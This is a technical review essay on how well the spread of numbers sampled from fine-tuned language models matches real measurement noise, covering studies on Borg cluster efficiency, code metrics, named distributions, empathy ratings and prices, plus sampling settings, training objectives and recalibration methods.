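If two cases have the same input but different outcomes, the difference is noise to any model given only that input. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* applies this idea to data from Borg, Google's system for assigning computing jobs to machines. The task is to predict a cluster's efficiency, measured in millions of instructions per second per unit of computing resource. Google's simulator can calculate the efficiency by restoring a real cluster's saved state and running the scheduling algorithm, but each result takes 1 to 18 hours, so a fast prediction would save a lot of computing.

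The outcomes are noisy because the scheduling algorithm is partly random and user demand fluctuates. The input is a long text giving the cluster's name and location, the time window, the scheduler's settings, the machine types and the measured performance of individual jobs.

To estimate the noise, the researchers sort the test cases into K groups with identical inputs, calculate the variance of y within each group and average the results:

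noise variance ≈ (1/K) Σ Var(y in group k).

A method that reads only those inputs cannot have an expected squared error below the variance that remains in the target when the input is fixed, so the estimate is a lower bound on the error of every such method.

The result depends on which features define the groups. Suppose efficiency averages 950 at night and 1,050 by day, and varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. If the input includes the time, the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If it doesn't, and half the cases come from each period, the variance is 10² + 50² = 2,600, so the standard deviation is about 51. In general, when features are removed from the input, the variance is the average noise variance for the full input plus the variance among the averages that the remaining features don't distinguish.

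The correct spread is 10 for a model that uses the time and 51 for one that doesn't.

In the Borg data, a model that read the longer text had a mean squared error about 100 times lower than the lowest error possible for methods that read only the scheduler's settings. So about 99% or more of the variance that looks like noise from the settings alone was predictable from the rest of the text.

The paper classes the extra variance from missing features as epistemic. But if model uncertainty means doubt that more training data would remove, this variance belongs with the observation noise. Another million examples that omit the time of day would not show whether a new case comes from the day or the night.

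Even the model with the longer text receives only part of the available input. The list of job measurements averages about 268,000 characters, and the default model cuts the input off after 2,048 tokens, so the correct spread for its predictions is the spread of outcomes given only the shortened text. Raising the limit lowered the validation loss, but going beyond about 3,000 tokens helped little. Including the time window also lowered the loss substantially.

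Grouping cannot check this model's spread because every full input in the data is unique, so each group would have one member and a variance of zero. Small groups also understate the noise variance, by half if each has two cases. The formula weights all groups equally, but an error floor for the whole test set should weight them by size.

The method would suit a model fine-tuned on the scheduler's settings alone. A tester could compare that model's spread with the variance in each large group, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The researchers did train a model on empty inputs, as a baseline for another score. Its draws should match the distribution of all outcomes, which would have been an easy first check.

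### Two peaks at one moment in time

The default Borg model is a small transformer with about 60 million parameters, and a version with 267 million produced the hundredfold reduction in error. The researchers trained these models from scratch on cluster data, without any general text, then fine-tuned them on a few hundred examples from a particular cluster. The results are therefore evidence about writing numbers digit by digit, and only indirect evidence about pretrained language models.

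For each input, the researchers took 128 draws and discarded any outside the range from 500 to 3,000, which contains all achievable efficiencies. Discarding these draws is sensible for point predictions, but it can make the spread look smaller, and it hides how often the model produces impossible values.

Plots of the remaining draws resemble the observed values on several clusters, including some with two peaks. No training input had two different outcomes, so the model must have combined information from similar inputs. This result is more impressive than the one in the LIFT test because the inputs were texts thousands of characters long rather than numbers on a line.

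The plot for a single input is harder to interpret. The researchers chose a time stamp because the values observed at that time had two peaks. They plotted 128 draws for one input with that time stamp against all of those values. Since every full input is unique, the values presumably came from inputs that differed in other ways, such as the scheduler's settings. If the settings caused the two peaks, the correct distribution for that input has a single peak, and a model that predicts two is too uncertain. The plot would look equally good for a calibrated model and for one that ignored the settings.

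A scatter plot compares the standard deviation of the draws with the squared error of the prediction. It covers one training run, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on 512 examples from one cluster. They describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

### A likelihood score that depends on the decimals

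The Borg study does have one numerical score for the whole distribution. It is

1 − NLL of the model / NLL of a model that reads no input,

with both values calculated on test observations. A score of 0 means that reading the input did not help. The researchers calculated it for the larger model over five fine-tuning runs per cluster, with 1,024 examples each. On three noisy tasks, the model did better by this measure than its point predictions would suggest. This is some evidence that it had learned more than the average outcome.

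The score is useful for comparing runs on the same data, but it has no fixed scale. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 100 overall and 10 for a given input, and both models predict the right normal distribution. The score is about 0.38 if the models write whole numbers and about 0.28 if they write one decimal place, because the extra digit adds the same amount to both negative log-likelihoods. The score also rises when the centre of the predictions improves, so it doesn't measure the spread alone. The paper doesn't report coverage.

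Another of its experiments shows a risk of choosing a model by rank correlation. Some versions saved after the validation loss had started to rise still ranked the cases well, so a tester who chose one for its ranking could get a predictive distribution that had already deteriorated.

### Memory use, speed and accuracy from code

The main model in *Regression Language Models for Code* is closer to an ordinary language model, because it reads text with a frozen encoder from T5Gemma, a Google model pretrained on general text. The researchers trained a decoder to write the digits. The model has about 300 million parameters and predicts quantities such as a program's memory use or a neural network's accuracy. Each point prediction is the median of 64 draws.

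The study scores the ranking of these predictions but reports no coverage, likelihood or calibration error. Its evidence on the predictive distribution is one set of plots, from an experiment in which the model first writes a neural network's accuracy and then its latency (how long it takes to run) on four devices. Each number depends on those before it. For a given network, draws with higher accuracy also tend to have higher latency, and the researchers conclude that the model has learned the positive correlation between the two.

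That correlation exists across different networks because larger ones tend to be both slower and more accurate. Repeated measurements of a single network need not show it, since retraining might raise the accuracy slightly but has no obvious reason to make the network slower. The slanted distributions may therefore reflect uncertainty about what kind of network the text describes rather than measurement noise.

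The researchers collected data that would allow a more direct test. They measured the latency of about 12,650 small graphics-processor programs five times each and saved the standard deviation of each set of measurements. The model learned to predict the median. If the noise is normal, the median of five trials has a standard deviation about 0.54 times that of a single trial, so a tester could multiply the saved standard deviation by 0.54 and compare the result with the spread of the model's draws. A larger spread wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because it could account for error in the centre of the model's predictions.

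Missing information can add error in these tests too. The CodeNet data set contains programs without the inputs they ran on, although memory use can depend on those inputs. On APPS, another data set, leaving out the problem statement lowered the rank correlation from 0.93 to 0.85. Some of the additional error is therefore noise that a model reading only the code cannot remove.

The same study also fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on about 218,000 examples. These models wrote numbers in their usual vocabulary with no constraints on their output, and they often produced units, other text or malformed numbers. Even with the median of 128 draws, their rank correlations for memory use on APPS were only about 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.90 for the main model.

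The comparison changes several things at once, including the architecture, the number format and the maximum input length, so it doesn't identify the cause. It does show that a small language model fine-tuned on many examples can fail at the prediction itself. Such a model could still be calibrated, but only if its predicted distributions were nearly as wide as the distribution of values in the whole data set, which would make them of little use.

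### Twelve chat models and named distributions

Baldelli and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown noise by asking chat models for random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. The training set had 1,988 prompts covering 24 types of distribution. The test covered new parameter values for those types and 12 types absent from training, with three settings each. The new types included mixtures with two, three or four peaks. The researchers drew 1,000 separate samples for each test prompt, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

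Training on sampled numbers took 1,988 steps, while training on the full target probabilities, a richer signal, took only 189.

Fine-tuning reduced the rescaled Wasserstein distance by a median factor of two to four. These are some of the results for the 12 new types:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on sampled numbers | After training on full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
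| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The huge improvement for Llama-3.2-3B came mostly from eliminating a few absurdly large numbers. GPT-OSS-20B also produced such numbers before fine-tuning, including one of about 10³¹ for a Poisson distribution with mean 1. But the error also fell clearly in models without such outliers, and the gains held across four rewordings of the prompt. No temperature setting let the original models match the fine-tuned versions in both accuracy and the share of valid numbers.

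The remaining errors are not small. They are measured as fractions of the width of the distribution's central 90%, which is 3.29 standard deviations for a normal distribution. An error of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a centre that is off by about 0.4 standard deviations, or a spread that is wrong by almost half. Drawing 1,000 samples from the true distribution would give an error of only about 0.01. Even Qwen3-14B's error of 0.053 on familiar types with new parameters corresponds to a spread that is wrong by about a fifth. These conversions are rough, because most of the test distributions weren't normal and the errors could be in the centre, the width or the shape.

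### What the training cost the models

Fine-tuning made many of the models worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. On a small version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score under strict marking fell from 0.49 to 0.41 after training on sampled numbers, and to 0.32 after training on full probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that learning to give short answers without reasoning may have caused this.

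Some models also became worse at following a required format. Before fine-tuning, every multiple-choice question that GPT-OSS-20B wrote had the required structure. The share fell to 35% after training on sampled numbers and 21% after training on full probabilities. But 10 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better after training on sampled numbers, as did 11 after training on full probabilities. Several of the larger models also improved their average score on general tests.

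These losses matter little for a model that will only do regression, but more for one that also has to explain its predictions or calculate something from them.

### Why sampling from a named distribution is not regression

The experiment shows that cross-entropy training can teach distributions to large pretrained models with ordinary vocabularies, not just to small decoders with special digit tokens. But the prompts state the distribution, so the models never have to infer the noise from single measurements.

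The experiment would become a regression test if the prompts gave a numerical input instead of each distribution's name and parameters, and the training set contained only one sampled answer per input. Comparing the results with the original ones would show how much accuracy the models lose when they have to infer the distribution themselves.

### Empathy ratings with artificial errors

In *UPLME*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied self-reported empathy ratings. Participants read news articles about suffering, rated their empathy from 1 to 7 and wrote a short essay about their reaction. The task is to predict the rating from the essay and a summary of the article. The ratings are noisy because online volunteers and paid workers can be careless with them.

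Hasan and colleagues added two outputs to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that processes text but does not generate it. One output gives the predicted rating and the other gives its variance. The method does not sample numbers, and its training loss explicitly rewards a suitable variance. Another loss term penalises high variance, most strongly on training examples where the prediction is close to the label.

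To test whether the variance reflected noise, the researchers added 3 points to 30% of the training ratings, so that a 1 became a 4, for example. Plots show higher predicted variance for the altered examples than for the others.

Singling out the altered examples is different from learning σ(x). If the altered ratings were chosen at random, nothing in the text indicated which ones had changed. The alterations would then add the same variance at every input, 0.3 × 0.7 × 3² = 1.89, and a model with the right σ(x) would not single out the altered examples. A model that does must have learned from those particular labels during training. That could be very useful for finding bad labels, but it doesn't show that the predicted variance is right for a new essay.

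The study also reports results on unaltered data, using a test set of 83 essays. The median calibration error over three training runs was 0.376, compared with 0.571 for an earlier method that the researchers adapted from computer vision. The average negative log-likelihood was 10.8, compared with about 2.1 million for the earlier method, whose predicted variances were close to zero.

The new method did better than this overconfident one, but its own predictions were still much too narrow. Its typical prediction error was 1.32 points, while its reported sharpness implies that its standard deviation was typically about 0.5 at most. A normal distribution with the same centres and a constant standard deviation of 1.32 would have a negative log-likelihood of about 1.7, far better than the method's 10.8.

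One comparison suggests a possible reason. Hasan and colleagues doubled the training set by copying each example and replacing 10% of the words with synonyms. This raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.42 to 0.61, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.20 to 0.39 and the negative log-likelihood from 3.4 to 13.2. Each copy kept the original's rating, including any error in it, so pairs of nearly identical texts had exactly the same rating, which makes the ratings look more repeatable than they are.

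The lesson probably applies to sampled numbers too. A tester who rewords training sentences to get more data should generate or collect a new measurement for each version. If that is impossible, the reworded examples are not independent evidence about the noise.

### Price ranges from a fine-tuned model

*Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) applies a larger model, Mistral-7B (about 7 billion parameters), to product prices and similar data. The researchers fine-tuned it to output quantiles of the price directly, so it gives a range without repeated draws.

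On three data sets, its calibration error was between 0.04 and 0.07. Its CRPS skill scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, so its CRPS was 73% to 92% lower than that of a reference forecast. Better point predictions may account for much of this gain, since they also lower CRPS.

The models differed more in sharpness than in calibration. Some simpler models that used only embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) from Mistral-7B or Qwen-7B also had very low calibration errors, but the Qwen versions had much wider intervals.

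Plots of the fine-tuned model's predicted distributions show single peaks, double peaks and long tails on different data sets. These shapes are plausible for prices, but the calibration scores are computed over all products together, so they don't show whether a product with an unusually wide predicted range really has an unusually uncertain price.

### Which claims have a score behind them?

The strongest evidence comes from tests where researchers knew the target distribution. There is least support for the claim that numbers sampled from a regression model vary as much as real measurements do.

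| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Borg model's draws have the same shape as the observed values | Plots, including one for a time chosen because it had two peaks |
| The Borg model's spread is larger where its errors are larger | Scatter plot from one training run, without a coefficient |
| Reading the input improves the Borg model's predictive distribution | Likelihood score, five runs per cluster |
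| The code model has learned how accuracy and latency vary together | Plots |
| Fine-tuned chat models sample more accurately from named distributions | Wasserstein distance for 12 models |
| The empathy model assigns more variance to altered ratings | Plots |
| The empathy model is better calibrated than an earlier method | Calibration error and likelihood, three runs |
| The price model's quantiles are right on average | Calibration error on three data sets |
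| The price model captures different shapes of distribution | Plots |

Only the likelihood score for Borg evaluates the distribution of numbers a model writes digit by digit after learning from noisy observations, and that model had no language pretraining. Park and colleagues report interval coverage for a fine-tuned language model on real data, but their plot comparing 90% coverage errors uses spreads they had already recalibrated.

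## What makes the spread too narrow or too wide, and how can it be corrected?

A fine-tuned model's draws can have the wrong spread because of the sampling settings, the length of training, the model it started from or the training objective. The sampling settings are the easiest to fix, since changing them requires no retraining. If the spread is still wrong, a tester can adjust it with held-out data, but a single correction factor cannot fix errors that vary with the input.

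### Temperature and top-p

Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applying this to a whole normal density divides the exponent, −(y − μ)²/(2σ²), by T, giving another normal density with variance Tσ². The standard deviation is therefore multiplied by √T, which is about 0.71 at T = 0.5 and 1.41 at T = 2.

Language models apply the temperature to one token at a time. If the next digit has two options, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.09 and 0.49, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.16 and 0.84. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that applying the temperature to whole answers is impractical because it would require a sum over every possible token sequence.

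Applying a temperature to whole answers can give a very different spread from applying it digit by digit. Suppose a model answers 49 with probability 0.45 and otherwise picks evenly among the whole numbers from 50 to 59. Its draws have a standard deviation of about 3.5. A temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers raises the probability of 49, the most likely single number, to 0.87 and cuts the standard deviation to 2.1. Applied digit by digit, the same temperature raises the probability of a leading 5 from 0.55 to 0.60, and the standard deviation stays at 3.5. At a temperature of 0, digit-by-digit sampling never produces 49. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) notes more generally that choosing the most likely token at each step need not produce the most likely sequence.

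Lowering the temperature can even make answers more varied. In a two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro, the first token is nearly an even choice. The second is almost a coin toss after the more likely first token, but almost fixed after the less likely one. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the more likely first token more common, which raises the entropy from about 1.05 to 1.08. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often this happens in real language models.

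The √T rule is a fair approximation for a single bell curve. The table gives the standard deviation of the draws, assuming that a model has correctly learned a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and writes answers such as 50.27 with one token per digit.

| Setting | Applied to the whole distribution | Digit by digit, centre at 50 | Digit by digit, centre at 49.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
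| Temperature 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Top-p also works on each digit separately, so the answers it removes depend on where the round numbers fall. At a setting of 0.9, it leaves two options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 unchanged, because neither reaches 0.9 alone, but if the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, it keeps only the likelier option. If the distribution is centred on 48.6 and the first digit is a 4 with probability 0.92, top-p removes every answer from 50 upwards, although 8% of measurements are that high.

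Setting both temperature and top-p to 1 avoids all of this. Any remaining error in the spread comes from the model's own probabilities.

### Training for too long

Memorised training values make the spread too narrow. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, analyse this problem in networks that output a mean m and a variance s² instead of writing digits. The loss for one example is

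½ [log s² + (y − m)²/s²].

Once the network reproduces a noisy training value exactly, the squared-error term is zero, and the loss keeps falling as s² shrinks. The slope of the loss with respect to s² is then 1/(2s²), which gets steeper as the variance approaches zero. In their experiments, the predicted variances shrank almost to zero unless held-out data corrected them, and the uncertainty estimates for new cases were extremely poor.

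Jordahn and colleagues also found that many existing methods worked well once corrected with held-out data, even when training had continued until the mean predictions stopped improving. So an overfitted spread is not always a reason to discard a model. But a language model that has memorised its answers may give the same answer on every draw, which is harder to correct than a variance output that is too small.

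*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives some direct evidence on language models, though not on numeric spread. In its experiment, models went through the training data ten times, and the prediction rejection ratio was measured after each pass. This ratio shows how well a confidence score identifies the outputs worth discarding. It fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next. The best confidence score also changed with the number of passes, so a score chosen after one pass might be the wrong choice after five.

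Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained language models to match distributions, using each example only once. They reasoned that cross-entropy training on samples encourages calibrated probabilities as long as the model has not started to overfit, which they took to mean at most one pass over the data. They later suspected they had trained too little, because a smaller batch size, which gives more updates per pass, clearly improved the match.

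One training pass may be too few for a table of 1,000 numbers, because the model also has to learn the function and the answer format. Too little training can leave the draws too wide, since the model has not yet learned how the average changes with x. A tester can save the model after each pass, take draws from each version at held-out inputs, and plot the spread with the held-out loss.

### Starting from a chat model

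Most open-weight models come in a pretrained version and a chat version, which is further trained to follow instructions. Sorensen and colleagues compared the two for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described a situation with a known distribution of answers, such as survey responses or random draws from an urn, and calculated the probability each model gave to every valid answer. They measured the gap between the model's distribution and the known one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

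The chat version had a larger divergence than the pretrained version in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven data sets. Sorensen and colleagues attribute much of this to "low-entropy, spiky distributions". On the urn task, the divergence was 0.185 for the Gemma chat model and 0.071 for the pretrained one. Llama was the exception on this task, with 0.086 for the chat version and 0.124 for the pretrained one.

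A second experiment counted the distinct valid answers to requests such as naming a prime number or a car model. In 100 attempts at temperature 1, the Gemma and Qwen chat models produced five or six on average, compared with 24 for Llama's chat model.

The task closest to regression is built from ESOL, a data set on how well molecules dissolve in water, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The average loss per answer was 8.4 for the pretrained Gemma model and 12.9 for its chat version. For Qwen it was 8.5 and 11.8, while the two Llama versions were almost equal. The higher loss of the Gemma and Qwen chat versions is consistent with overly narrow distributions, but it could also come from worse predictions of the centre.

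Further training can undo the narrowing. Spectrum Tuning trains models on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks with varied answers, keeps the other tasks for testing, and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss only to the answers. Before this training, the average divergence was 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the chat models. Afterwards it was 0.069 for both. A few hundred regression examples might not have the same effect as this large and varied training set. Where a pretrained version is available, a tester can fine-tune both it and the chat version and compare their spreads.

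Another proposed remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the observed token slightly less than all the probability and to share the rest among the other tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) also found that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues report that label smoothing can preserve calibration during fine-tuning but helps much less in some settings, which they link to the size of the model's internal layers and vocabulary.

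Label smoothing is a poor fit for digits. If the training target gives 0.91 to the observed digit and 0.01 to each of the other nine, a model that learns this perfectly gets the tens digit wrong in 9% of its draws. This would raise the standard deviation of answers around 54 from 1 to about 9. Spreading the remaining probability over the whole vocabulary would do less damage, but it would also hardly widen the valid answers, because most of it would go to tokens that are not digits, and the tester discards those answers.

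### Why squared error favours identical answers

Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. The model draws several answers, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A natural reward for regression is the negative squared error, −(d − y)², where d is the drawn answer and y is the true value. Park and colleagues use this reward as a baseline.

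This reward penalises all spread. If the draws have mean m and standard deviation s, and the observations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

σ² + (m − μ)² + s².

Training cannot reduce σ², but it can reduce the other two terms to zero by making every draw equal to μ. With σ = 1, a model with the correct distribution has an average squared error of 2, while a model that always answers μ has 1. The reward therefore favours the second model, even though its draws contain no information about the noise.

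### Rewarding a set of draws

Park and colleagues replace this baseline with a Distribution-Aware Reward. The model produces 12 draws for each training input at temperature 1, and the set's reward is its negative CRPS against the observed value. To divide credit among the draws, the method removes one at a time and recalculates the reward. A draw earns credit if removing it lowers the reward.

Their example has a target of 5 and draws of 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of all three draws together is 0.89, and lower is better.

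| Draw | Squared-error reward | CRPS without this draw | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

Under the new reward, the 8 gets as much credit as the 4 because it is the only draw above the target, even though it has the largest error. The 3 gets little credit because the 4 is on the same side of the target and closer to it. Training compares each draw's reward with the average reward of its set, so squared error makes 3 and 4 more likely and 8 less likely, whereas the new reward makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely.

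The reward has a small bias towards narrow draws because it uses the K² version of CRPS. With 12 draws, this version favours a spread of 0.85 times the noise. Leaving out one draw at a time does not change this, because the score of the remaining draws does not depend on the one removed. Park and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that it disappears as the number of draws grows. The K(K − 1) version would be an obvious alternative.

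The training algorithm may add another bias. Park and colleagues use GRPO, which divides the rewards for each input by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models highly overconfident when they were trained to state the probability of a random yes/no outcome, while two similar algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can push a calibrated probability too high. If an event happens 70% of the time and the model states 0.7, the log-likelihood reward pushes the stated probability up by 1/0.7 when the event happens and down by 1/0.3 when it does not. Weighted by frequency, these pushes cancel. The division makes them about equal in size, so the stated probability keeps rising because the upward pushes are more frequent. This does not prove that GRPO narrows numeric draws under a CRPS reward, but it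 would be worth repeating the experiment without the division.

The new reward does not remove the risk of memorisation either, because with a single observation per input, the CRPS is lowest when every draw equals that observation. Park and colleagues trained for up to 300 steps of 256 examples, almost 13 passes through the 6,000 training examples in each of their code data sets, and kept the version with the best validation performance. They describe the reward as a practical training signal and do not claim that it recovers the true distribution.

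### What the new reward achieved

The synthetic task has one input, x, and an output distribution with two peaks whose positions, weights and widths change with x. With 1,200 training observations, the new reward gave the best rank correlation of the language-model methods and followed the pattern better beyond the training range. However, an ensemble of conventional networks designed for normal noise had a lower point error. Park and colleagues plot the predicted spread but do not score it against the known values, such as the standard deviation of about 0.63 at x = 0.

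For the real data, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and averaged 32 draws per prediction. On the running time of graphics-processor programs, the rank correlation was 0.61 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.60 with the squared-error reward and 0.66 with the new reward. On the memory use of Python programs, the correlations were 0.93, 0.92 and 0.96, in the same order. The new reward also gave the lowest errors on three molecular data sets, which cover solubility in water (ESOL), the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves (FreeSolv) and how readily a molecule dissolves in fatty substances (Lipophilicity).

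The average coverage error of the 90% intervals over these five real data sets was 0.15 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.42 for the squared-error reward and 0.03 for the new reward. Park and colleagues had already recalibrated these intervals, using the same variance adjustment for each method, so the figures are not the coverage errors of the raw draws.

A 90% interval can cover at most 100% of observations, so intervals that are too wide can contribute an error of at most 0.10. The error of 0.42 must therefore come mainly from intervals that missed too often, even after recalibration. This is plausible for a model whose draws are often identical, because rescaling a spread of zero still gives zero.

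The raw spreads look much less impressive. The table gives the standard deviation of the draws, then the root-mean-square error of the prediction, in the same units.

| Data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.171 / 0.881 | 0.157 / 0.878 | 0.255 / 0.871 |
| FreeSolv | 0.317 / 2.755 | 0.179 / 2.561 | 0.311 / 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.219 / 0.820 | 0.056 / 0.822 | 0.128 / 0.776 |

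In a calibrated model, the root-mean-square error would be about equal to the spread. Here it is at least three times the spread in every case, including under the new reward. A few very large errors can raise the root-mean-square, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large in every case. Part of the gap may come from errors in the centre of the draws rather than from measurement noise, so the spread could still be close to that noise. But it is far too narrow as an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be.

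After training with the new reward, the draws were narrower than after ordinary fine-tuning on four of the five data sets. On the memory task, their standard deviation was 303 bytes, while the average error was about 29,100 bytes. The better coverage after recalibration suggests that the width of the draws better matched the size of the error from input to input, so a common adjustment worked better.

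Two other results fit this reading. The share of running-time cases in which the 12 raw draws fell on both sides of the observed value rose from 38% to 54%, still well short of the expected 85%. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward did not help on the running-time task, where the rank correlation was 0.59, possibly because extra spread is of little use if it appears at the wrong inputs.

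### Which objectives aim at a point?

*Beyond Token-level Supervision* also uses the squared-error reward, applying reinforcement learning to models that had already learned to write numbers digit by digit. This lowered the average root-mean-square error of the median prediction from 0.548 to 0.519 on 100 tabular problems. In one example, the entropy of the draws fell by more than half during training. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning tends to sharpen the distribution too much, which harms the uncertainty estimates.

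A test in the same paper takes k draws for each case and keeps the one closest to the observed value. The reinforced model does better with one draw, but the original model overtakes it as k grows because its draws cover more of the possible values.

The paper also reports a lower Wasserstein distance after training, but this is not evidence of better calibration. The distance is between the draws and the single observed value, so it equals the average absolute error of a draw. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the correct distribution scores 1.13 on average, while a model that always gives the true mean scores 0.80. The measure therefore favours a collapsed distribution, for the same reason as the reward does.

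Regression-aware fine-tuning also aims at a point but treats the spread differently. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, calculate the mean of the model's distribution from the probabilities of a grid of numbers, and minimise

(y − Σ p(v) v)²,

where v runs over the grid. Unlike a squared error for each draw, this loss depends only on the mean. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always answers 50 has the same loss as one that answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the best solution has the correct mean even if the grid is coarse, as long as it includes the smallest and largest possible values. The spread can be anything from 0 to 50 in this example, so draws from such a model are not evidence about the noise.

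They abandoned cross-entropy because a tiny probability on a distant number hardly affects that loss but can badly distort the mean. Someone who needs both an accurate mean and a realistic spread could keep cross-entropy and add the squared-error term to it, although the relative weight of the two would need testing.

*Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* trains a model to predict a distribution by applying the pinball loss to its 200 quantile outputs. For the 0.9-quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of observations fall below the prediction. Averaged over many quantile levels, the pinball loss approximates CRPS up to a constant factor, so the true distribution minimizes the expected loss.

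Training a model to predict quantiles does not guarantee that they will be calibrated. On used-car prices, Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 0.054, while Phi-3B, trained with the same loss, had an error of 0.395. Predicting quantiles did not reduce Mistral-7B's accuracy, though. On Amazon products, its median prediction was off by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for a version trained only to minimise squared error.

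Park and colleagues found that quantile outputs did worse than squared-error reinforcement learning on the running-time and lipophilicity data. Their comparison probably understates what quantile outputs can do, because their standard quantile setup freezes the language model and trains only a small network on top of it. The price study, by contrast, fine-tuned the whole model.

| Objective | What it aims at | Spread at the optimum |
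|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on digits | Distribution | Equals the noise |
| Squared error of each draw | Point (the mean) | Zero |
| Squared error of the distribution's mean (Lukasik and colleagues) | Point (the mean) | Not determined |
| CRPS of a set of draws (Park and colleagues) | Distribution | Slightly below the noise with 12 draws |
| Pinball loss at 200 levels | Distribution | Equals the noise, but given as quantiles |

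These optima assume unlimited data, not one observation per input.

### Adjusting the spread with held-out data

Recalibration leaves the trained model as it is and changes how a user turns its draws into a forecast. It needs observations that were not used in training, and a separate set to test the result. The available methods have different guarantees.

Variance scaling multiplies every predicted spread by the same factor c. For n held-out observations y with predicted means m and spreads s, the normal likelihood is highest when

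c² = (1/n) Σ (y − m)²/s².

Each draw d then becomes m + c(d − m), which keeps the centre and the shape of the distribution. The scaled spread includes the error in the centre. For example, if the noise is 1, the spread is 0.8 and every centre is off by 0.4, c is about 1.35 and the new spread is 1.08. The method guarantees only that the squared error divided by the rescaled variance averages 1 over the held-out data. The 90% intervals will have the right coverage only if the standardised errors are also normal. With 200 held-out observations, c is typically accurate to about 5%, but a few cases with almost identical draws can make it far too large, because their tiny s inflates the average.

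Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed, can also correct the shape of the predicted distribution. For each held-out case, it records the probability that the model placed below the observed value. If 95% of these probabilities are below 0.98, the model's 0.98-quantile becomes the new 0.95-quantile. A model whose spread is 0.8 times the correct size would produce these figures if the noise were normal. With enough held-out data, the method gives overall calibration at every level.

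Quantile recalibration can only assign new quantile levels to the values that the model already predicts. If many observations fall outside the range of the draws, no choice of quantile will include them. If the draws are identical, every quantile has the same value. Estimating a 0.98-quantile also takes many more draws than estimating a standard deviation.

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage for any model and any shape of noise, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. One version calculates |y − m|/s for each held-out case. With 199 held-out cases, the 90% interval for a new case is m ± qs, where q is the 180th smallest of these values. The new case's own value of |y − m|/s is equally likely to have any of the 200 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 180 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the interval contains y.

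That guarantee is an average over new cases and over possible held-out sets. With any one held-out set of 199 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about two percentage points. The result is also only an interval, which doesn't show how likely the different values inside it are. A poor model still gets the right coverage, but its intervals are very wide.

A tester could also fit the temperature. For classifiers, Mattei and Loureiro describe choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Except in degenerate cases, there is only one best value, and a single adjustable number is unlikely to overfit. The same method could be applied to digit tokens, but a higher temperature also makes rare leading digits more common, which creates outliers that variance scaling would not. At a temperature of 1.5, a wrong tens digit with probability 0.001 becomes about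 ten times as likely. If that digit moves the answer by 10, it adds about 1 to the variance, as much as the original noise in most of the examples here.

### Why one factor is not enough

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, but the model's spread is 0.5 for negative x and 1.5 for positive x, with half the data on each side. Variance scaling multiplies both spreads by 1.49, to 0.75 and 2.24. The 90% intervals then cover 78% of observations for negative x and almost 100% for positive x. Overall coverage is 89%, so a reader who saw only that number would probably think the correction had worked.

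The conformal intervals cover exactly the promised 90% of outcomes overall, but 80% on the left and almost 100% on the right. Multiplying all spreads by the same factor leaves their ratio at three to one, when it should be one to one. Quantile recalibration has the same limitation because it applies the same relabelling to every input.

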